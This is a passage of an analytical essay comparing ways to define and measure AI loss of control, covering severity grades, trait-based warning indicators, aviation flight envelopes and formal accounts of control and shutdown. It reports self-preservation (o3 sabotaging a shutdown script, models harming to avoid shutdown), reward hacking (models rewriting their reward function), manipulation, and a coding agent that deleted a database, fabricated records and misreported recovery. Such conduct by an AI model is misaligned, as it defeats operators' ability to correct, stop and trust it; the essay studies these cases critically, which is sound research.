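The estimate for the email assistant has a similar problem. In that story, people become anxious about writing to each other and increasingly distrustful. Stix and colleagues assume that an extra 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, develop an anxiety disorder, at a medical cost of $2,305 each per year. They call this estimate conservative. It includes the cost of treatment but not the anxiety itself or the distrust.

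### Harm without loss of control

A more basic difficulty with the email assistant example is that nothing in the story suggests its makers were unable to switch it off. They didn't notice for years what it was doing to people. The story describes a harmful product, and the harm would have been just as great if they had noticed and kept selling it for profit.

The grades measure the harm that follows from loss of control, so anyone using them must first decide whether control was lost. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, which would score 74 even though nobody controls the weather. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues use their second filter to make this decision, but the filter accepts a scenario that fits any one of four conflicting definitions, which leaves the disagreement about what control is unresolved. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* instead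 defines control before examining how people could lose it.

People can also lose control without suffering any measurable harm. Suppose AI systems permanently take over every government but run the world well. The verbal definition of Strict loss of control arguably covers this case, since the playbook describes existential catastrophe as humanity losing control over its future. But the economic cost would be zero or negative, so the formula would not give it a positive score.

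The method hides this gap because two of the four "extinction" scenarios are mainly about disempowerment. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote them, describe humanity permanently losing power and suggest extinction as a likely or salient way for that to happen. Stix and colleagues treat both scenarios as extinction and list how to quantify disempowerment without extinction as an open question.

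The playbook uses a separate term, "suspended" loss of control, when an AI system has, for instance, begun gathering resources but the damage hasn't happened yet. Officials may not know they are in this situation, and even if they do, they can grade it only by predicting how large the eventual damage will be.

### What grading gains

A yes-or-no definition has to use one threshold for everything. With grades, a regulator could ask companies to record Deviations and prepare emergency plans for Bounded events, while concentrating on preventing Strict ones, which might leave nobody to carry out a plan. Stix and colleagues argue that laws should distinguish the grades for this reason. If laws treat them alike, governments may overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

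Some Deviations may also be early warnings of something much worse, but Stix and colleagues don't yet know which ones and call for research on how to tell.

Grading still leaves arbitrary boundaries. An event that costs $1.3 billion is a Deviation, while one that costs $1.5 billion is Bounded. But both score about 62, so reporting the score along with the grade shows that the events were nearly equal. A law with a single threshold of 51 victims doesn't show when events on either side of it are nearly equal.

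Later papers have adopted the idea of grades more readily than the exact scheme. *Signals in the Noise* treats Apollo's three grades as a scale of severity and adds time as a second dimension to include people losing influence gradually. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes Bounded loss of control as high in severity but low in persistence. That description would cover the trading system that lost $50 billion in ten minutes, but it conflicts with the playbook, which says Bounded events are difficult to contain. It also leaves no grade for the phone program, which is low in severity and high in persistence.

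The same paper criticises work on loss of control, including the playbook, for doing little to assess systematically whether AI systems have the relevant capabilities. The grades don't measure probability. A scenario that scores 100 may be far less likely than one that scores 64, and a government deciding how to spend its money needs to know how likely each scenario is as well as how serious its consequences would be.

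*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* builds on the idea of a taxonomy. It first sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and then grades severity separately in three classes, whereas Apollo's graph combines the two. In the lowest class, the response to a hostile AI system might be to monitor more closely and isolate the affected machines. In the highest, governments might shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. If regaining control would be impossible, no response plan would help, so the paper recommends investing beforehand in safeguards such as physical shutdown switches for power plants. Its irrecoverable outcomes include the complete marginalisation of humanity, so it covers disempowerment, which a scale of dollars leaves out.

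Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels that do not require any estimate of harm. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or production. If a model copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, investigators could record an indicator the same day, whereas under Apollo's scheme there would be no damage to grade.

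## Can loss of control be defined by traits of the AI system?

A definition based on the system's traits could classify the model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing. If testers find such a trait before release, the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back.

Such a definition has to name the right traits, and someone has to be able to measure them. Aviation has a precedent.

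### Five flight envelopes

Loss of control in flight is one of the deadliest kinds of air accident. Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield report in *Loss of Control in Flight* that 90% of such accidents between 2012 and 2016 were fatal. Pfifer, Venkataraman and Seiler write in *Quantifying Loss of Control Envelopes via Robust Tracking Analysis* that an aviation safety team defined the term to include a "significant, unintended departure of the aircraft from controlled flight". An investigator applying this definition has to judge what counts as controlled flight.

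In 2004, the engineers Wilborn and Foster proposed a definition based on measurements. They arranged ten variables in five pairs. For each pair they drew an "envelope", the range of combinations they expected in normal flight, including the emergencies that flight manuals cover.

| Envelope | What it compares | What leaving it can indicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse aerodynamics | The angles at which air meets the aircraft, vertically and from the side | A stall, or a roll caused by sideslip |
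| Unusual attitude | Pitch (nose up or down) and bank (tilt to one side) | Nose more than 25° up or 10° down, or a bank of more than 45° |
| Structural integrity | Airspeed and the load on the aircraft | Flying too fast or overloading the structure |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch and the pilot's pitch commands | The nose isn't following the controls |
| Dynamic roll control | Bank and the pilot's roll commands | The roll isn't following the controls |

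Some of the measurements depend on the aircraft's own limits. Airspeed, for example, scores 0 at the speed that sets off the stall warning and 1 at the maximum operating speed. If those speeds are 120 and 340 knots, an aircraft flying at 362 knots is too fast, with a score of (362 − 120) / (340 − 120) = 1.1.

The last two envelopes use the aircraft's current angle plus the change expected over the next second. An aircraft banked 50° to the right and still rolling right at 20° per second has a "dynamic roll attitude" of 70°. If the pilot is already steering hard left, the aircraft is rolling in the opposite direction to the controls.

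Leaving one envelope is normal, even in an aggressive manoeuvre, while leaving two is borderline and leaving three or more is loss of control. A pilot who deliberately banks to 50° at a safe speed leaves only one envelope. If the aircraft is also flying at 362 knots and its roll is far enough out of step with the controls, it leaves three. That counts as loss of control, even if the pilot recovers a few seconds later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, would require recovery to be extremely costly or impossible.

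This approach works in aviation partly because engineers understand the physics, such as why a wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and because instruments record the relevant variables throughout a flight. Wilborn and Foster also had data from past flights, which they used to set the size of the envelopes and check that leaving them indicated loss of control.

The definition also doesn't require anyone to find the cause. In *Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accident Analysis*, Belcastro and Foster found that these accidents have many causes, which act in combination more often than alone. Ice, a failed engine and a pilot's mistake can all push an aircraft out of the same envelopes.

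Even so, Pfifer and colleagues point out that loss of control is so rare that there is little data for checking the definition's limits. They add that the limits ought to vary with an aircraft's weight, balance and flap settings. They propose calculating some of the limits from a mathematical model of the aircraft. The safe region would end where a measure of how badly the aircraft follows commands exceeds 1.3 times the design standard. This method is possible only because engineers can write equations for how an aircraft responds.

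The envelopes don't match pilots' judgements very closely either. Macedo and colleagues put six test pilots in a simulator with problems such as engine failure and icing, and asked them to rate each manoeuvre on a ten-point scale where 10 means control is lost. The ratings had only a weak to moderate correlation with the number of envelopes crossed. Six pilots are too few to settle which measure is better, but the result shows that precise limits don't guarantee agreement about control. Bromfield and Landry ask in the subtitle of *Loss of Control In Flight* whether it is "time to re-define" the term.

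### From flights to models

Wilborn and Foster's definition classifies what an aircraft is doing, whereas most tests of AI traits measure what a model can do or tends to do. An airliner that can bank at 60° isn't out of control while it flies level. Similarly, a model that can deceive people may never have deceived its operators. Testing for traits can therefore help a company decide whether to release a model, but finding a trait doesn't establish that anyone has lost control.

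Risto Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic review of the evidence for such traits, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, in October 2026. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, but they limit their review to systems that seek power. Such systems gather resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal.

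To find the relevant traits, they read works that explain how such a system could escape control, including arguments by Bengio, Carlsmith and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They extracted eight traits and graded 19 existing studies of them, making 25 assessments because some studies covered more than one trait. The last column of the table shows how the verdict would change if the graders were stricter or more generous.

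| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Strict to generous grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Makes and carries out plans on its own | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creates and maintains copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues an unintended goal that happened to work in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
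| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in the reward used to train it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Tries to avoid being shut down | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows facts about itself and its circumstances, and uses them | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
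| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs in order to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly to highly plausible |

### How good is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues graded each study on three kinds of validity. One experiment they reviewed illustrates each kind. In it, Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in invented crises where the models faced shutdown, and found that models sometimes took harmful action to avoid it.

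**Construct validity** is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. The experiment was supposed to measure self-preservation, but harmful action was the only way for a model to protect its goal. Some models also reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own survival. The experiment may therefore have measured how models solve a problem when only one solution is available.

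**Content validity** is whether a test covers the whole property it is meant to measure. The crises tested how models react to an immediate threat, but not slower forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources in advance.

**External validity** is whether the results would hold in real use. A model might behave differently in an office than in an artificial crisis, especially if it can tell that the crisis is a test.

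Three authors independently rated each kind of validity as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was used. If the majority rating for any kind of validity was "insufficient", the evidence was considered speculative. Two or more majority ratings of "reasonable" made the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on which way the evidence pointed. Any other combination made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The self-preservation experiment was rated "caution" on all three kinds of validity, so it made self-preservation weakly plausible.

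The authors then combined the verdicts for each property. They rated replication as speculative because two studies of similar quality disagreed. One found signs that models could replicate themselves, while the other found that models fell short on the tasks required for replication. For situational awareness, the best study found that models failed the relevant tests. Some of the studies that suggested otherwise couldn't distinguish a model that understands its situation from one that has memorised a public test.

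The evidence on reward hacking shows why a weak verdict can still be worrying. Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they hadn't been trained to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training to discourage such behaviour didn't eliminate it. The experiment shows that the behaviour can arise, but not how often it would arise under ordinary training.

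"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence supports the property but has serious limitations. A forecaster can't translate this grade into a probability of loss of control, such as 5% or 20%. Agency, for example, received this grade even though there is little doubt that some AI systems can act autonomously. Several studies showed models completing software tasks by themselves, but the evidence is weak because it doesn't show that they could do the same in very different and more dangerous work.

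Uuk and colleagues argue that high external validity may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't recreate the real conditions. This seems right, since it would be irresponsible to release a model onto the internet to find out whether it can survive there. But this limit doesn't fully explain the weak verdicts, because two "reasonable" ratings are enough for a strong verdict. The best study of situational awareness reached "highly implausible" with only a "caution" for external validity.

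The ratings are also rough. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, but a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance gives only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Uuk and colleagues attribute this partly to how often the raters chose "caution", the middle grade, which accounts for 79% of individual ratings. A measure designed for such lopsided data gives 0.67. Still, when most ratings are the same, they do little to separate strong studies from weak ones. The raters may also have seen the same AI-generated critiques of the studies before scoring, in which case their judgements weren't fully independent.

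A bigger limitation is that the systems in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. The search for studies ended in August 2025, more than a year before the review appeared. Uuk and colleagues warn that their findings will go out of date quickly and say several properties are trending upward, so their rating of "weakly implausible" for situational awareness shouldn't reassure anyone about newer models.

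Some later evidence points towards self-preservation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a September 2025 paper from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In Palisade's initial trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could continue a task. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it for some models. These models clearly interfered with shutdown, but it is less clear whether they were trying to preserve themselves or just to finish their work, so the question about construct validity remains.

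### Seven indicators and six levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at IST use a list of traits for continuous monitoring. They borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An "indicator" is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, such as a build-up of military equipment, and an "indication" is evidence that it is happening.

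Their February 2026 report proposes seven indicators of loss of control. Deception, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation also appear on Uuk and colleagues' list. The other four are:

- **Scheming.** The system covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation.** The system exploits vulnerable users or influences its operators, for example to gain access to resources.
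- **Unauthorised resource acquisition.** The system obtains tools, permissions or outside help beyond what it is allowed.
- **Model and behaviour drift.** The system gradually becomes less truthful or less compliant with safety rules as people use it.

The warning levels depend mainly on where indications appear, how often, and in what combination.

| Level | Name | Main criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
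| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or products |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Several studies of the same indicator, or isolated incidents in products |
| 3 | High | A consistent pattern of incidents across products, two or more indicators in one system, or behaviour that becomes more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
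| 5 | Emergency | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and there is harm at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals with cascading effects |

The scale starts with traits of the AI system and moves to outcomes. A laboratory finding is enough for level 1, and a company could agree in advance to increase monitoring at level 2. The top two levels refer to actual harm, and level 5 also requires something close to loss of control itself.

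Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say what the current level is, and their criteria make it hard to work out. In their account of the deleted database, the coding agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its user that nobody could restore the data. They count this case as deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident in a product, it belongs at level 2. But it also shows three indicators, along with apparent concealment and measurable harm, all of which are criteria for level 4, "Severe". If meeting any one of those criteria is enough, this contained incident puts the world at level 4. If all of them are necessary, it doesn't, because the incidents must also be widespread.

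Tkeshelashvili and colleagues infer from the agent's actions that it was deceiving people to protect itself, but this is also debatable. The agent might have generated the records to get past an automated check, and it might simply have been wrong about restoring the data, since language models often make confident mistakes.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give one example of goal misgeneralisation with better evidence. Researchers trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running right. Moving the coin distinguished two goals, getting the coin and running right, that had led to the same behaviour in training. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also classify insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than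 7,700 AI-generated files. That figure doesn't reveal any goal, because the models may just have copied bad habits from the public code they learned from, as human programmers do.

### Traits without loss, and loss without traits

Suppose a laboratory keeps a model with all eight properties that Uuk and colleagues describe on a computer with no network connection. The model lies to the staff and tries to copy itself elsewhere. It fails, and the staff delete it. They had control throughout, so having the properties isn't sufficient for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues accept this, saying that nobody has shown that the eight properties are enough when they occur together, and that safety measures might control even a misaligned system.

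Perhaps no container would hold a sufficiently capable model, since a very persuasive one might talk a guard into connecting it to the internet. If so, control depends on how strong a trait is compared with the safeguards, but neither list includes a threshold for persuasiveness. Wilborn and Foster, by contrast, could set a limit of 45° for an aircraft's bank angle.

People can also lose control of a system that has none of these traits. Suppose a simple AI controller at a waterworks crashes while the pumps are running and stops accepting commands. The controller doesn't plan or deceive anyone, but the staff can't stop the resulting flood until someone reaches the pumping station. Uuk and colleagues deliberately exclude systems that are merely unpredictable.

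They also exclude passive loss of control, so their list wouldn't cover a benefits office whose staff have forgotten how to work without its software. The same gap would affect attempts to detect gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions bit by bit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a warning that armies and companies could become too dependent on automation to keep meaningful control, yet none of their seven indicators measures dependence. To detect dependence, investigators would have to look at the people as well as the AI system, for example by asking how many staff can still do the job by hand or how long it would take to switch back.

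Even a power-seeking system doesn't seem to need all eight properties. A system that seized the data centre it already ran on wouldn't have to copy itself, and one that could hack into everything it needed wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

If all eight properties were necessary, the review's conclusion would also be hard to defend, because evidence that models lack situational awareness would count against this kind of loss of control, however good the evidence for deception was. Uuk and colleagues can still call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall because that verdict summarises the general state of the evidence. They don't calculate it from the eight separate verdicts, since there is no validated model of how the properties combine.

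### Who chose the traits?

Uuk and colleagues took their list of traits from people who argue that a power-seeking AI system could escape human control. IST developed its list through expert interviews, two crisis simulations, and four closed meetings between April and October 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts. Both lists include these traits because knowledgeable people already expected them to lead to loss of control.

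Expectations also affected which studies Uuk and colleagues reviewed. They gave priority to influential work and left out studies that didn't explicitly discuss loss of control. They acknowledge that influential studies tend to report striking results, which probably biased the sample towards positive findings. They argue that this bias makes it more telling that the evidence was still weak. That's a fair point about whether models have these traits, but it doesn't help establish whether the traits lead to loss of control.

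A definition can reasonably start from expert expectations. Wilborn and Foster also began with features they associated with loss of control, such as an inability to keep the wings level, but they could then compare their envelopes with real flights. AI researchers have no comparable record, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control doesn't yet exist. A test can show that a model deceives people, but nobody can yet say how much more likely such a model is to escape control. A company that treats a test finding none of the listed traits as proof of safety assumes that the list is right.

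Researchers could start by checking the lists against smaller failures. They could ask operators to stop or correct various AI systems in controlled trials, record how often the operators fail, and see which traits predict those failures. Unauthorised resource acquisition would be a good trait to test first because it is the closest thing on either list to leaving a flight envelope. An operator can set a system's permissions in advance, and logs can record each unexpected connection or request for access. An investigator could then count the violations without having to decide whether the system was scheming.

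## Does control have to be defined first?

An investigator could count an AI agent's unauthorised connections without deciding whether anyone had lost control of it. Deciding that requires knowing what being in control consists of, which most writing on AI doesn't explain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a July 2026 preprint by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, finds that even works that discuss loss of control at length don't first establish what control is, so it is unclear what people would be losing. Tsinghua CISS notes that people generally understand loss of control as the opposite of control. Once control is defined, any situation that falls short of it is a loss of control.

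People can recognise clear cases of lost control without a definition, such as a driver whose car slides off an icy road. Disputed cases are harder, such as the benefits office that can't take its decisions back from an AI system without stopping payments for months. Two people could agree on every fact about that office and still disagree about whether it has lost control, because one means the ability to switch the system off and the other means the ability to get money to claimants. To resolve the disagreement, they need to say which ability they mean.

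The main proposals are functional-role definitions. They identify control by what a controller does, so a thermostat, a ship's captain and a government ministry can all be controllers.

### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable" goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states. Travelling faster than light doesn't qualify because it is impossible, and winning a fair lottery doesn't qualify because nobody can do it reliably. The definition also excludes anything that is a "foregone conclusion". People want the sun to rise every morning, but they don't control it, because it would rise whatever they did.

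An older and more common approach treats control as a relation between two things. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), for example, system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about a state that A desires. Chin and colleagues don't require a second system. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook. He isn't in control of feeding himself, even though he controls his fields.

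They call whoever sets the goal the "entity" and whatever it uses to achieve the goal the "system". The entity could be a person, a company or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians. It has to meet four requirements to be in control:

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** The entity can choose attainable goals, and can replace them when they fail or stop being useful.
2. **A working control loop.** The system senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to see what changed.
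3. **Requisite variety.** This term comes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. It means that the system has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heater that copes with a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks requisite variety.
4. **Goal alignment.** The goals of the system's parts serve the goals of the whole, at least where they meet. A delivery company needs its drivers to aim to deliver parcels on time, but it doesn't matter if a driver also wants to learn the guitar.

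### Four ways to lose a city's food supply

Suppose a city's food agency aims to make sure everyone can buy enough food near home. An AI system forecasts demand at each shop, orders the stock and dispatches the trucks.

A flood then closes the port. The agency ought to switch from its usual goal of well-stocked shops to a simpler one, such as enough bread and rice for everybody. But the software can optimize only for the targets its supplier built in, and changing them would take months, so the trucks keep delivering whatever sells best. The agency has lost the ability to reset its goals. It could also lose this ability gradually, if officials approved the system's suggested targets for so many years that they stopped forming their own views.

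The control loop can fail at any stage. The system might fail to sense what elderly people need because it estimates demand from a shopping app that few of them use. It might also decide badly because of feedback. A shop that has run out of bread sells none, and if the system naively treats this as a lack of demand, it sends even less bread the next day. Or the system might order the right amount of bread, but the trucks might arrive after the shops have closed.

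Suppose the agency needs 400 trucks in a blizzard. If it owns only 300, it lacks what Chin and colleagues call intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do. If it owns 500 but the software never sends a truck outside its home district, it lacks effective variety, which is what the system will actually do. AI can also weaken the people who would otherwise step in. Chin and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people worked with an AI assistant that was later withdrawn without warning. They then solved 57% of a set of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Dispatching trucks is very different from solving fraction problems, but an agency that relied on its former dispatchers in a blizzard would run a similar risk.

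AI can also make the environment harder to cope with. If someone used bots to place a million fake grocery orders, the agency might not be able to pick out the real ones. A backup supplier would help only if it didn't fail at the same time. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so two rival suppliers could easily share a fault.

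The fourth requirement can fail if, for example, the agency rewards the system for reducing waste, because the easiest way to reduce waste may be to stop sending fresh food to districts where sales are hard to predict. The system would then achieve its own goal but not the agency's. Systems of equal rank can also have conflicting goals, as when the city's traffic software bans trucks from the centre during the hours when the food software sends them there.

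These four failures overlap. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A rubber seal couldn't cope with the cold, which is an example of insufficient variety. But NASA launched that morning partly because its goal of frequent launches conflicted with its goal of safe ones, which is an example of misalignment. The four requirements therefore work better as a checklist than as a way of sorting accidents into types.

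In every version of the food story, officials could still have switched the AI off. A definition of loss of control based only on whether people can shut down a model would exclude all of these versions.

### Controlling the machine

Most other accounts of control start with the AI system. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car would respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

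- **Explicit control.** The car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control.** The car uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place.
- **Aligned control.** The car infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control.** The car doesn't wait for a command. It stops at a gym, because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from some exercise.

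Yampolskiy argues that people can't have both control and safety. People give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so an AI that obeys them can be unsafe. If the AI makes the decisions instead, people are no longer in control.

This argument is weaker if control can exist at several levels. The passenger whose car stops on the highway gets the stop she asked for, but she may lose a safe journey, which matters more to her. If she lets the car choose where to stop, she gives up control of a small matter but is more likely to keep control of the important one. She loses the ability to set the goal only in the gym example. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's related "control paradox," in which more control in one area tends to go with less in another.

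Uuk and colleagues based their developer-centred definition of loss of control on Yampolskiy's two middle types, implicit and aligned control. They hold that a misaligned system isn't necessarily out of control, but that one robustly pursuing its developers' objectives will remain controllable.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give some reason to doubt that alignment guarantees control. Their example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking. The chatbot acts, the user decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the chatbot then decides whether to comply. Write H = 0 if the user asks for a shutdown and S = 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The chatbot is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

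- **Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. In words, if the user asked for a shutdown, the chatbot would certainly shut down. The "do" means that we put the request in by hand, so a chatbot can't qualify merely by making sure that nobody ever asks.
- **Vigilance.** The chatbot ensures that the user asks for a shutdown whenever, given what the user can observe, letting it continue has a lower expected value for the user than shutting it down.
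- **Caution.** The expected value of shutting down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome for the user. Without this condition, a chatbot could be perfectly obedient and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the user.

Suppose talking to a chatbot is worth +1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and switching it off is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys its users and doesn't manipulate them is worth 0.5 on average, because the users who dislike it switch it off. A second chatbot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It also shuts down for exactly the right users, so it is also worth 0.5 on average and is "shutdown aligned" in Carey and Everitt's terms.

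Few people would say that the users of the second chatbot were in control. Carey and Everitt test this by supposing that the users change their minds and come to care only about being obeyed. The second chatbot would then disobey them every time, and its value would fall to −1, which is worse than switching it off. An agent is "non-obstructive" if it never does worse than being switched off, however the users' preferences and behaviour change. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the user vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

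Uuk and colleagues could reply that a *robustly* aligned chatbot would notice that its users now wanted to be obeyed, and would obey them. That seems right, but then robust alignment already includes responding properly when people change their minds. If so, alignment guarantees control only because control is part of what they mean by alignment.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge a practical problem with the formal definition. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the user. Anyone who could write that down in full could build an agent to pursue it directly, and would have much less need to give the agent instructions. The definition is still useful for diagnosing failures of control. The benefits office, for example, fails the caution condition if switching off its software would leave people without money, even if the software obeys every command. Control in this sense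 also depends on both the agent and the person, so an alert operator might control a system that a tired one doesn't.

### Control as staying within limits

Safety engineers have a less demanding approach. Barrett and colleagues apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complicated systems such as aircraft and power plants. STPA treats a system as a set of controllers, each meant to keep some process within stated limits, called safety constraints. Control is lost when a process goes outside its limits.

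An engineer using STPA on the city's food supply would take four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as people going hungry, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a district with less than two days' food.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. Here, officials set targets for the AI system, the system directs the trucks, and the shops report their stock.
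3. Look for unsafe control actions. The system might fail to send a truck, send one it shouldn't, send it too late, or stop deliveries too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen. Perhaps the shops' reports arrive a day late, so the system's picture of the shelves is wrong.

The method can find accidents in which no component fails. Barrett and colleagues stress that a combination of components could be dangerous even if each one, including the AI, does exactly what its designers intended. The shop that gets less bread because it has none to sell is a simple example, since the shop, the forecast and the truck all work.

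STPA covers much of what the last three requirements of Chin and colleagues cover, but it doesn't cover the first. Somebody has to decide which losses matter before the analysis starts, and the method doesn't test whether the city can still change that decision. Barrett and colleagues also limit their study to a simple control system in operation. They say it doesn't fully address systems that have many AI agents, improve themselves, or lack a single controller.

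### Control as giving orders

Tsinghua CISS suggests applying two tests from international law to AI systems in place of armed groups. The tests help to establish whether a state is responsible for the actions of an armed group it supports. A state has "overall control" of the group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered particular acts.

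The two tests give opposite results for the coding agent that deleted a database. If the user had set up the agent and planned its work, the user arguably had overall control. But the user hadn't ordered the deletion and had even forbidden changes, so the user didn't have effective control of that act.

Neither test seems well suited to defining loss of control. People use agents to avoid ordering each step, so under the strict test they would lack control of most of what any agent does, even when it performs well. Under the looser test, a company that planned and equipped an agent could still count as controlling it while the agent defied its instructions. The tests were made for assigning blame, where a finding of no control helps the accused, so a developer might want to prove that it had lost effective control.

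### Control of what?

These accounts differ most over what people are supposed to control. For Yampolskiy, and for Carey and Everitt, it is the AI system, while for Chin and colleagues it can be anything people care about, such as food, friendship or the quality of public services.

| Account | What people control | How they lose control | Does it cover gradual disempowerment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
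| Chin and colleagues | Whatever they want to achieve | They can't set goals or reliably achieve them | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues, after Yampolskiy | An AI system, as its developers | They can't reliably predict or steer it | No |
| Carey and Everitt | The shutdown of one AI agent | It disobeys, misleads them or becomes indispensable | Only where an agent becomes indispensable |
| Barrett and colleagues | A process with safety constraints | It goes outside the constraints | Only if someone has set a relevant constraint |
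| Tsinghua CISS, effective control | Particular acts of an AI system | They didn't order the act | Not as such |

Either kind of control can exist without the other. People have lost control of the unstoppable AI that only proves theorems, but of hardly anything else. In the food story, the agency lost control of the food while still controlling the AI.

The choice matters most for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving human preferences because of the incentives they create, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, every company might replace staff with obedient AI systems because its competitors were doing so. Each system could have a working off switch, but a company that used it would go out of business.

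In gradual disempowerment, it is hard to say when anyone loses control if the definition centres on the machine, because no system disobeys. On Chin and colleagues' account, this is clearly a loss of control, because people can no longer achieve what they want and perhaps no longer decide what they want.

In 2024, the philosopher Adam Bales divided disempowerment into three mechanisms. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A machine-centred definition would cover domination if the systems resisted their operators, but it could miss the other two. Chin and colleagues' definition covers incapacitation almost explicitly.

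Disenfranchisement is a harder test, because AI systems might decide everything and still give people all they want. Under the foregone-conclusion clause, if food arrives every day regardless of what anyone does or decides, the people who eat it don't control whether it arrives. The definition therefore seems to count well-fed people with no influence as having lost control. Chin and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it counts in favour of their definition, since a definition that required people to go without something would miss this case.

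The broader account also leaves room for people who doubt that controlling AI is always good. Sven Nyholm has argued that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, isn't, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. Chin and colleagues don't require people to control AI systems directly. A shepherd can move a flock with a dog's help without directing each sheep. However, a capable AI that nobody controls could threaten people's food, safety and politics at once, so anyone who wants control of those things will usually need considerable control over the AI too.

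### Is every power cut a loss of control?

The breadth of Chin and colleagues' account is also the main objection to it. They write that "some control" has been lost when any of the four requirements fails. One of their examples is from 2022, when an Air Canada chatbot promised a passenger a discount against company policy. They also count a person's death as a complete loss of the ability to set goals, which would make every fatal accident a loss of control. They accept that losing control in this sense has long been possible.

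On this account, being in control doesn't require success every time, which somewhat narrows what counts as losing control. If a power company's goal is to supply electricity 99.98% of the time, the power can be off for about 1 hour and 45 minutes a year. A single one-hour cut is within that goal, so the company may never have lost control, but a three-week blackout would be well outside it.

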